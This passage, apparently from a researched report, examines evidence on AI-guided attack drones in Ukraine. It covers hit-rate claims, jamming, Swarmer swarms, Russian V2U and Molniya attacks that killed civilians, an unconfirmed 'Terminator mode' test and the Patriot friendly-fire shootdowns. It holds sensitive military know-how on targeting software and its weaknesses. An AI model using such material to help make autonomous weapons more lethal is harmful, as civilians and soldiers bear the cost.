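| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 1.4 to 2.7 times |

CSIS's "three to four times" is correct only if pilots succeed 20 per cent of the time, which is the top of its own baseline range. The first row of the table is probably the relevant one for an army that has to send out barely trained crews, while the last row applies to an army that already has good pilots.

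The two sides of the comparison may also use different standards of success. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a particular point. A skilled pilot often aims for the thinnest armour. If pilots count a strike on the wrong part of a tank as a failure and users of the software count it as a success, some of the gain comes from this difference in scoring.

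### One crew's own count

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) provides better evidence about pilots because Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept records during his six months on an FPV team in the Donbas. His team flew without terminal guidance. In 43 per cent of sorties, the drone struck the intended target and exploded. In about another 10 per cent, it struck the target but the charge didn't go off.

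His figures give very different success rates depending on what counts as an attempt and as a success:

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Drone struck the target, per sortie | about 53% |
| Drone struck the target and exploded, per sortie | 43% |
| The same, per drone supplied | about 32% |
| The same, per mission requested | 20–30% |
| Precision strike that no other weapon could have made, per mission | under 10% |

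The third row accounts for the quarter of drones that could not take off because of a fault. Its figure is slightly too low because the team repaired a few of them. The fourth row includes missions that the team turned down because of weather, technical trouble or interference. The figure in the last row is so low because most sorties went after targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit.

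The same records allow a rough check on the 70 to 80 per cent claim. Enemy jamming ended 31 per cent of the sorties, while jamming by the team's own side and signals from other drones ended about 3 per cent each. If onboard software had saved all of these flights, about 90 per cent of the drones would have struck their targets. With the same share of duds, 73 per cent of all the drones would have hit and exploded. CSIS's range is therefore possible, but only if the software saves nearly every drone that loses its link.

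Terminal guidance cannot do that, because a drone that loses contact before the pilot has found a target has nothing to lock on to. One Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with drones after launch, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). If half of the team's link failures came before lock-on, perfect guidance would have raised its success rate from 43 to about 58 per cent, a worthwhile gain of about a third but far less than a fourfold one.

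This result comes from one team in one sector, and another team might have lost more drones to jamming. Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, referring to drones in general. If jamming makes ordinary pilots less successful, the software's advantage grows even without any improvement in the software.

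### Reports from the units

Soldiers who tried the software in 2024 and 2025 were much less impressed than its developers. "Michael", who commands the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, said his unit had tested it "a couple of times" with inconclusive results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* summary. The software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from the background. Developers claimed an 80 per cent hit rate, which Michael said a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment could match.

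A couple of tests can't settle the matter, since software that works 75 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of failing at least once in two attempts. But other units described similar problems. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, a pilot from the 110th Brigade called the technology "raw" and said it handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. Heorhii Volkov, a drone commander in the Khartiia Brigade, said trees confused it and it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found it most useful when the target was already burning. In one attack on a concealed vehicle, his team switched it on only after the first hit.

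The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years reported that guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones but was mediocre on the small quadcopters used at the front. He said FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. CSIS puts the average range of automatic target recognition in combat at one kilometre. Different cameras might explain the gap, since recognition depends on how many pixels the target fills.

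These accounts don't necessarily contradict the high figures, because hit rates may depend on the target. CSIS describes VGI-9, the guidance product that lets the pilot make small corrections, as most effective against large targets such as tanks and artillery. Lyuba Shipovich, whose organisation runs a Ukrainian drone project, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best against fixed, valuable targets 40 to 120 kilometres away. The same software could hit 80 per cent of radar stations in open fields but rarely hit a motorcycle in a wood.

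Ukrainian units started using guided FPV drones on a large scale in March 2024, but most had lost interest by June, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, the head of the drone software company Twist Robotics. He blames another company for selling cheap kits without training, saying the kits failed when soldiers set them up badly. Sakharchuk has a commercial reason to blame a rival, but his account illustrates that a hit rate depends on the crew and the installation as well as the software.

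Many units chose fibre-optic drones instead. These trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands, so jamming doesn't affect them. This makes them a fairer comparison for onboard guidance than ordinary radio-controlled drones. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, judged them far more effective than AI targeting. But according to Jajcay, the cable can snag, and ten kilometres of it roughly doubles the drone's price.

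### Adoption and performance in 2026

Adoption has grown quickly from the 0.5 per cent of production in 2024. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. That would have been about a million drones. If half the drones in a fleet become three to four times as likely to hit, a fleet of the same size scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits, well short of the "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" that Breaking Defense described.

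Ukraine does not seem to have published how close it came. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that FPV drones got AI guidance on a large scale from 2025, and fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026. That spring, the fixed-wing drones began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys far behind the front. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) said that AI selects or recognises the target in almost every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show publicly. Auterion, a Western drone software company, told Resilience Media that it had shipped more than 30,000 units in a year.

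All these figures measure use, and none includes a hit rate. Wide use does suggest that soldiers find the guidance helpful, especially after the disappointment of 2024, but the benefit is not necessarily large. Makarchuk estimates that simple AI targeting adds about $150 to the price of a drone. Jajcay's sorties cost about $500 each in materiel, so the targeting pays for itself if it raises the number of hits by 30 per cent. For his team, that would have meant raising the hit rate from 43 to 56 per cent.

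Ukraine's national totals are larger but harder to interpret. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov reported 819,737 successful strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025 and said that video confirmed every one, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. An arms-industry representative said in РБК-Украина's *Как FPV-дроны создали в Украине новую оборонную отрасль* that Ukrainian forces received 3 million FPV drones that year. The ratio of the two figures, 27 per cent, is not a hit rate, because the strikes include those by bombers, which can return and strike again, and crews did not necessarily launch all 3 million drones within the year.

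In May 2026 Ukrainian drone units hit almost 180,000 verified targets, according to the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, in haqqin.az's *Главком Украины об успехах операторов дронов*. That is about 2.6 times the monthly average of strikes in 2025. Drone deliveries grew at least as fast. By April 2026 the forces had already received more than 92 per cent as many FPV drones as in all of 2025, or at least 2.8 times the monthly rate. The extra drones alone could account for the extra hits, so the increase does not show that guidance improved. The strike totals for May 2026 and for 2025 may also follow different counting rules, and neither separates guided drones from the rest.

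Two other percentages that often appear in this discussion measure different things. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which attack other aircraft, succeed in more than 60 per cent of missions, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*. Finding a drone against the sky is a different problem from finding a truck under trees. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems showed vehicles on a screen with confidence scores beside them and said that the company's model identified Russian vehicles with over 80 per cent certainty. A network can give a wrong identification a score of 80 per cent, and a drone can still miss a vehicle that the network has identified correctly.

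The same 2026 article quotes an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces who had seen AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests. He said they regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, including tanks in fields, although developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of such tanks. He expected this to improve with time. He was describing failures to find targets, while most of the high hit rates are for steering towards a target that a pilot has already found.

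### Molniya and the case for simple software

Molniya, Russia's most widely used guided drone, does not need to recognise targets because its operator picks them. It is a fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, which volunteers first built in garages. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, once the operator locks on, the software follows a moving object that contrasts with its surroundings and corrects the drone's course towards it, even if the link to the operator fails. The software does not classify the object, so it cannot tell a tank from a bus.

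Software that only follows contrast and motion is more dependable than a classifier in some respects. A classifier can fail when a vehicle has new paint, a cage of bars or a covering that was not in the training pictures. The simpler software doesn't need to have seen the vehicle before, so its makers don't have to retrain it for every new type. It also needs less computing power. But it depends on the target standing out. A parked truck under netting doesn't move or contrast with its surroundings, and smoke or a second vehicle crossing in front of a target could draw the drone away. More elaborate systems also lose their targets. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

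Molniya is also less discriminating, though how much this matters depends on when something goes wrong. As long as the lock holds, the drone attacks what the operator chose, and a classifier would add little. If the lock slips from a military truck to a civilian car, software that recognised cars could in principle break off. Molniya will carry on. All the judgement about what to attack is therefore the operator's, and it ends at lock-on unless the link survives. (Russia's V2U drone, which reportedly selects targets itself, is a different case.)

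CSIS calls drones of this kind "sufficiently reliable" but gives no hit rate for Molniya. It reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet. The difference may reflect price more than accuracy. A Lancet costs around $50,000, while Molniya cost about $300 at first and about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link for reconnaissance. Even at $5,000, a drone that missed four times in five would cost $25,000 per hit, half as much as a Lancet that never missed.

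### Swarmer's group missions

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that coordinates groups of drones, and combat missions using that software are the best-documented use of anything like a flock in war. One officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*. The unit usually flew three drones at a time. The largest group reported in combat was eight drones, though the company had tested a group of 25.

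Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes how the operator and the drones divided the work. The operator marked out a search area and ordered the attack once the drones had located a target. One drone scouted, identified the target and plotted a route. The others, large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs along a trench, calculated when to release them. Swarmer says that humans approve its strikes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

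By 2026 the company's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, was describing a larger role for the software, in which ten drones would be ordered to find and strike any tanks or jamming systems in a given area (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). He compares this to a "kill box", a zone in which forces may fire freely, and says that whoever assigns the task must make sure no civilians are inside, as with rocket artillery. If nobody approves the individual targets, the drones would be an autonomous weapon system under the American definition.

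If nearly every vehicle in an area is military, even a mediocre detector will be right about most of what it flags. But drones may search for much longer than a rocket takes to land, and a family could drive into the area in that time. Kupriienko also says that an operator cannot step in when a swarm goes wrong, as they could with a single drone. The safety of such an attack would then depend mostly on someone's judgement of the area before launch.

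Swarmer's software has reportedly flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but the company has not given a success rate for them. Kupriienko says cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread, so many of those missions probably involved little coordination. Early missions overloaded the drones' communications, according to Straight Arrow News. A hundred flights of three drones are useful experience, but they are weak evidence that the software can manage the 690 drones the company says it can.

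### What would make a comparison fair

Even accurate records can make guidance software look better than it is. Suppose that pilots and software both hit 80 per cent of parked vehicles and 30 per cent of moving ones. Crews have learned to use the software mostly on easy targets, so 90 per cent of its attacks are on parked vehicles, compared with 20 per cent of the pilots' attacks. The software will then have a hit rate of 75 per cent and the pilots 40 per cent, although replacing one with the other would not change the number of hits. Volkov's habit of saving the software for burning vehicles would have this effect.

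The choice of crews can bias hit rates in either direction. If the best crews get new equipment first, their skill will look like a benefit of the software. If commanders give it to beginners because it takes less than a day to learn, the software will look worse than it is.

A further difficulty is deciding which flights to count. The chance that one drone does its job is a product of several chances, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

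P(success) = P(takes off) × P(reaches the area) × P(locks on) × P(hits) × P(explodes)

If a drone attack depends on five steps with success chances of 75, 80, 90, 80 and 80 per cent, its overall chance of success is about 35 per cent, even though the drone hits 80 per cent of the targets it locks on to. A planner who used the 80 per cent figure instead of 35 would order fewer than half the drones required. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) offers planners a probabilistic model for estimating how many drones a campaign needs and what they cost.

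Hits are also hard to confirm. An attack drone's own video stops on impact whether or not the charge explodes, so seeing the result takes a second drone. Drones that lose their link before impact may leave no video of what they hit, which is a problem for training as well as for counting hits. The footage may also not show whether a human or software was steering. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, reported that one had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

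A unit could deal with most of these problems by running a trial. It would fit the same guidance software to every drone and, for each mission a commander requests, randomly decide whether the crew may switch it on. It would count every requested mission, including those that never took off. People who did not know which method the crew had used would record from a second drone's video whether the attacking drone hit its target, something else or nothing. Adding fibre-optic drones as a third group would show whether the software beats the alternative that many units prefer.

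The trial would need only about 30 missions with each method to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 75 per cent. Detecting a difference between 40 and 50 per cent would take nearly 400 with each method. Both numbers are for independent missions, so a unit that flew them all on a few heavily jammed days would need more. The unit would also need to sort results by target, weather and jamming, and the enemy could make them obsolete within months. Still, an army that launches hundreds of thousands of drones a month could repeat the trial.

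### Tired pilots and wrong targets

An army should compare a new weapon with what its crews actually achieve, rather than with what its best pilots can do on a good day. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped the five-week basic course and learned on the job, and even experienced ones routinely missed and crashed into trees or power lines. CSIS also lists fatigue and stress among the reasons to move a pilot's work to software. It is therefore partly right to argue that software doesn't have to be very good because it only has to beat exhausted, half-trained pilots.

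Terminal guidance takes over after the pilot has chosen the target. If a tired pilot mistakes a tractor for a howitzer and locks on to it, the software will steer the drone to the tractor more accurately than the pilot could have. Suppose pilots choose the wrong vehicle in 2 per cent of sorties. Raising the share of drones that reach their targets from 15 to 75 per cent would then raise the number of wrongful strikes in 1,000 sorties from about three to 15. The number would fall back to three if the army launched a fifth as many drones, but Ukraine has been launching more.

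Software that also chooses the target would remove the tired pilot's mistakes and add its own. Judging which is worse requires knowing how often each attacks the wrong thing, which hit rates don't measure. Two drones could each hit their intended target in 75 of 100 attacks, a hit rate of 75 per cent. All 25 of the first drone's failures might end in empty fields, while the second flies into fields 20 times and into civilian cars five times.

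Nobody has published a rate of wrongful attacks for either pilots or software in this war, so the two cannot be compared on that measure. Fedorov's total of 819,737 counts successful strikes and leaves out mistaken ones. One expert warned in UNN that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are uneasy about autonomous weapons, especially if false positives could lead to friendly fire. In place of measured rates, there are a small number of incidents that investigators have tried to reconstruct from wreckage, video and witnesses.

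## Reported failures and attacks without an operator

To show that a drone attacked without an operator, an investigator has to establish that nobody was steering it and that software picked the target. Calling the attack a failure also requires knowing what the people who launched the drone wanted it to hit. Very few of the incidents described by analysts and journalists meet all these conditions.

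### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

The V2U is a small winged Russian attack drone that crews launch from a catapult. Russia first used it in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence service said its key feature was the ability to search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

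In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who examines captured drones and works closely with the army, reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), he said the drones had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. CSIS's study of Russia's drone industry states with fewer reservations that the drones left a planned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians. It treats this as evidence that they selected targets themselves and even made decisions as a group.

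Villagers could have seen drones circle and dive, but they would have needed to know the drones' plan to tell that the drones had abandoned it, and CSIS doesn't mention that anyone recovered one. Human pilots might also circle before attacking if they spotted a crowd on their video.

At that time, operators could take manual control of the V2U through a Ukrainian SIM card, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare*, which draws on Beskrestnov's early findings, describes the drone as both "controlled via LTE mobile networks" and controlled by AI. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those recovered in October and November had none. Beskrestnov had already written in September that he had just received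 a third captured V2U without a modem, according to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026).

An operator could therefore have been in control in May. A modem doesn't prove this, since the crew might only have been watching the video, or the link might have failed. But the best evidence for full autonomy, the missing modem, dates from months after the attack.

In September 2026, Beskrestnov, by then advising Ukraine's president on technology, said that Russia had started to enable AI control in the V2U "this year", according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Taken literally, this would mean that the seven drones of May 2025 were not under AI control. However, in September 2025 he had already described V2Us as attacking autonomously, so he may have meant that Russia began using AI control widely in 2026.

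Even if the drones did choose their targets, the software may not have made a mistake. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or that its developers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because both armies use such vehicles. An engineer would try to fix the software only in the first case.

### What captured drones reveal

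The case for autonomy is stronger for the V2Us of late 2025. They had no modem or other outside link, so no pilot could have been steering them when they attacked.

A person may have chosen the target even when a drone attacks without a link to an operator. The drone can fly to a point that somebody marked on a map, or compare its camera view with a stored photograph of a building and dive when they match. Cruise missiles have used picture matching for decades, and people pick their targets. To show that software chose the target, investigators have to find an object detector on board and learn what its developers trained it to detect.

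CSIS says the V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available object detector. It also says the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is puzzling, because such detectors normally assign a class to every object they detect. A list of those classes from a captured drone would be much better evidence of what it was looking for than this description.

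The evidence that V2Us coordinate with one another is weaker. Beskrestnov photographed different colours on their wings and said the drones used them to recognise each other and stay in formation. CSIS describes groups of six or seven that fly at staggered heights. After air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. CSIS suggests that each drone identifies its neighbours by their markings, but says it cannot confirm this inference.

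The explanation is plausible because unarmed trials have shown that drones can flock by sight. But Long War Journal presumed that the drones communicated by mobile network or Wi-Fi, which was possible while they had modems. Drones following the same stored route a few seconds apart would also look like a formation, and the paint might only help ground crews tell them apart. Investigators could settle the question by finding software on a captured drone that recognises the markings. Painted wings would be a poor explanation if a group kept formation on a dark night.

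Findings from one captured drone also go out of date. The Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso reports that analysis of downed V2Us suggests their developers update the code almost weekly. A drone captured in November might therefore have had more than 20 updates that drones from May lacked.

### Attacks on petrol stations

On 1 May 2026 drones hit four petrol stations in three districts of Kharkiv and an administrative building in a fourth. Early reports identified them as V2Us, according to 24 Kanal's *Целили специально по заправкам* (2026). A local correspondent told the channel that the drones had elements of AI, by which the correspondent meant that the operator can see where the drone will hit. That describes a remotely controlled drone, so a news report that a drone "has AI" is weak evidence that it flew without an operator.

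Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War described reports that Russia had programmed V2U drones in advance to attack petrol stations, according to 24 Kanal's *Оккупанты целятся по АЗС* (2026). Beskrestnov said such strikes often targeted the gas equipment, one of the most vulnerable parts of a station. If the reports are correct, the software was attacking the civilian objects its users wanted it to hit.

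Investigators have more physical evidence about an attack in Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. The New York Times described the attack in August, using accounts from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and its Russian edition report that, according to these sources, operators sent the drone to that station and left the software to choose what to hit during the last part of the flight. The developers had presumably trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building beside the station and did not reach the tanks.

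The drone appears to have been a new version of Molniya. Earlier versions only followed an object the operator had locked on to, but Beskrestnov said Russia began putting AI on new ones in 2026.

*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found a small computer in the wreckage, with its data unencrypted and its object-recognition code still readable. The computer held pictures of the terrain and a list of the kinds of object the software could recognise and attack. The investigators found no antenna for remote control. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computing module was one of its products. This supports the account of the hardware, but the evidence about the software comes only from the Ukrainian side.

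The immediate failure was probably in navigation. The software may have recognised a tank and flown straight at it with a wall in the way, or it may never have found a tank. Investigators could tell these apart only from a record of what the software detected in the last seconds of flight. The attack killed three people, but a simple strike log would record it as a miss.

The headlines made the drone sound more independent than it was. Katola's title describes it as choosing its own target, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) called it fully autonomous. People chose the petrol station, and the software at most chose which part of it to hit. If the drone could attack only at that station, its task was close to terminal guidance, but if it could have attacked any propane tank on the way, it was much closer to an autonomous weapon system.

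### Ukraine's "Terminator mode" test

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers two years earlier. The drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who supplied the technology.

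His team sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched them to what he called "Terminator mode". From then on, nobody had a link to the drones or could see their video. Crews later flew ordinary piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit one truck, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

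If the account is accurate, the test shows that such drones can find and kill people. Even this is an inference, because nobody saw the attacks. The piloted drones arrived later, and in an area of heavy fighting, a shell or another drone could have caused the same damage.

The result Kokhanovskyy described is more modest than his claim that when his team launches the drones, "we know everything will be dead". Two soldiers and a truck would account for three of the ten drones if each target took one, and the fate of the other seven is unclear. Three hits in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of between about 7 and 65 per cent.

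The test provides almost no evidence about whether the drones can tell one target from another. Suppose one program attacks only soldiers and military vehicles, and another attacks anything warm that moves. In an area that contains only soldiers and their trucks, both would produce the same result. Testers can distinguish the two programs only if the drones encounter people and vehicles they should leave alone. Twenty-nine such encounters without an attack would rule out an error rate above 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This test couldn't have produced any, because the drones' instructions were to destroy everything in the area.

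The lack of video makes the problem worse. According to Small Wars Journal, an attack of this kind may leave no operator logs or footage to show what happened. If one of the ten drones had killed a wounded man or a villager who had stayed behind, the crew might never have known.

Tom's Hardware reports that one academic thought the test must have shown that keeping humans involved is militarily more effective. The academic presumably inferred this because Ukraine didn't repeat the test. Disappointing results would explain that, but so would the official ban.

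An earlier attack without operator control may have taken place in Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces there had used weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, that were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. The panel did not report that any drone had killed someone in that mode.

### Helsing's HX-2

The software on the HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, can suggest a target, but a pilot has to confirm it before the drone completes the attack on its own. The complaints about the drone mostly concern more basic problems.

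In early 2026, German newspapers and other Western media reported that Ukrainian soldiers had found technical faults when they tried the drone in 2025. Soldiers quoted in Die Welt said that many of the drones were not ready to fly or crashed shortly after take-off, and that few hit their targets. Helsing rejected the reports and called the first results "encouraging", according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

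A DW reporter then watched a crew near Pokrovsk try to use one. The crew had chosen a day with good weather. At the first attempt the motor did not start, and the technicians had trouble connecting the drone to its ground station. It took off at the second attempt, but clouds had gathered by then, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew gave up. On their next mission, which the reporter did not see, the drone hit a truck. The soldiers credited the better weather and showed DW a video of the strike filmed from a reconnaissance drone.

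These missions support the complaints about launching and show that the drone has trouble in cloud, but one hit in two missions is too little data to estimate how often it hits. The soldiers also told DW about other shortcomings that they did not want made public. Their commander said that the software could not detect whether a target was already destroyed, so a pilot who relied on its suggestions might waste a drone on a wreck.

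By July 2026 Helsing was saying that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of the drone's performance in war. That is a reasonable objection to the newspaper reports, but it applies equally to the company's own "encouraging" results. Helsing had announced an order for 6,000 HX-2s in early 2025, well before this evidence existed. The company did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate.

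The unit's senior sergeant still wanted to keep using the drone. He said Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, had also performed badly at first, but hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk after improvements. Drones that fail early may therefore work better once they are finished, but soldiers who receive the first versions can expect similar failures.

### Failures in other countries' trials

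Trials away from the front have also gone badly. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Virtus, an attack drone from the German company Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts at exercises with British and German forces. A drone with a hit rate of 50 per cent would miss four times in a row about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence that Virtus's hit rate in those exercises was below 50 per cent. It doesn't show how far below, since four misses would be unsurprising at a hit rate of either 5 or 30 per cent.

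In the summer of 2025 the US Navy tested uncrewed boats from two companies off California. One boat stalled, and a second ran into its side and went over its deck. Reuters reported that earlier in the trials, an uncrewed boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, which capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed software faults and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separately supplied autonomy software. The boats' systems and the autonomy software might each have passed their own tests.

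### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries have examined two friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot, an American air-defence system, in far more detail than any of these incidents. Patriot's software classifies aircraft and missiles from their radar tracks. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

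In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The jet should have identified itself by answering a coded radio signal, but its equipment did not reply, probably because of a power fault. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They believed a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

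A narrower definition of the threat, a working transponder or a better link to headquarters might have prevented the shootdown. A person had to approve the launch and did so because of the software's mistake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. It also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in earlier training exercises. People therefore knew about part of the problem before the war but sent the system to Iraq without solving it.

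### Sorting the failures

The cases involve at least five kinds of failure, each of which investigators would look for in a different place.

| Kind of failure | Example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Patriot's software classified a jet as a missile | Recorded sensor data and the software's output |
| Navigation | The drone in Zaporizhzhia did not get around a building | Flight log, camera images, map data |
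| Coordination | One uncrewed boat ran into another | Messages between the systems, with their times |
| Hardware | An HX-2's motor did not start | The part itself and maintenance records |
| Human supervision | A Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification | Interviews, displays, training records |

One accident can involve several kinds of failure. The loss of the Tornado combined a sensing error, a hardware fault and a failure of supervision. An army that recorded only one cause would probably choose the crew's decision, because it came last, and leave the others uncorrected.

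The attack on Velykyi Burluk cannot be placed in the table with confidence. It was a sensing failure if software chose the market by mistake, but not if pilots chose it or developers deliberately included civilian vehicles among the targets, because the drones then did what people told them to do. The "Terminator" test does not fit in the table either, because its organisers did not define any attack within the area as a mistake.

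### From incidents to failure rates

One confirmed attack on the wrong object disproves a claim that a weapon cannot make that mistake. It also gives testers a situation to recreate, such as a target with a building in front of it. To estimate how often the mistake happens, testers also need to know how many times it could have happened.

Suppose n drones fly, each attacks something wrongly with probability p, and each wrongful attack has a chance r of becoming public. Then

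expected number of public reports = n · p · r

By Beskrestnov's estimate, Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day in mid-May 2025. At 40 a day, it would launch 10,000 in about eight months. If five wrongful attacks became public in that time, and there were no others, the rate would be about 0.05 per cent of launches. If only one wrongful attack in a hundred became public, the rate would be about 5 per cent. Nobody knows what share becomes public, so the five reports can't show which rate is right.

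The chance that a strike is reported also depends on where it happens. A strike on a village market has dozens of witnesses, but one on a farmer's car between the front lines may have none. A drone that correctly flies past a bus without attacking it produces no report. Reports can also overstate the number of failures by autonomous drones if some of the drones had pilots. Analysts can mistake a piloted drone for an autonomous one, or the reverse, as the disputed Lancet strike on a naval drone illustrates.

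Several reports may come from a single witness. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes V2U attacks on groups of people, including at markets. An AI generated its summary from press coverage, and the summary closely resembles what Beskrestnov wrote that September. Someone who found the attacks in the database, in Long War Journal and in CSIS's study might count three confirmations when there was perhaps one original observer. Entries could also become more numerous only because journalists had become more interested in the subject.

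For Patriot, the Defense Science Board had some of the missing numbers. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the campaign, and some 60 Patriot units were monitoring the sky, so the system had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, which looks like a tiny error rate. But by the official count, Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the whole war, so an alarming share of its known targets, roughly two in every eleven, were friendly.

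## How combat footage changes models and designs

A failure can improve the next drone only if somebody records it, finds the cause and changes the software or hardware. In Ukraine, drone crews, a data team in the Ministry of Defence and private companies share this work. A fix is of little use if the enemy has changed tactics by the time it reaches the front.

### One failure through the cycle

Suppose Russian troops start covering their trucks with a new kind of netting, and a Ukrainian recognition model stops detecting the trucks. This example is hypothetical, but Ukraine uses the steps that follow.

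A reconnaissance crew films one of the trucks. The video goes to DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, where several analysts can watch the same stream and mark what they find on a digital map. DELTA receives tens of terabytes of data a day, according to CSIS, so software ranks the streams by how much is happening in them and places flights over nearly empty fields lower. This ranking could hide a failure that developers need to know about. If the software doesn't detect trucks under the new netting, it may treat their field as empty and rank the stream low, and the footage will reach the training set only if a person happens to notice it.

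Someone then has to draw a box around the truck and label it. The ministry did not have enough staff for this, so volunteers and company teams helped. The ministry's Avengers team wrote common rules for them, covering things like image resolution and season, and built models to assist them. Even so, at 30 seconds a frame, labelling five million frames would keep about 21 people busy for a year.

To fix the problem, a company retrains its model. It assembles thousands or tens of thousands of pictures of the target, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, which summarises a New York Times article from November 2026. The training program adjusts the numbers inside the network until the network's answers match the pictures' labels more closely. A model retrained only on pictures of netted trucks can get worse at recognising trucks without nets.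 Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually address it by mixing old pictures with the new ones.

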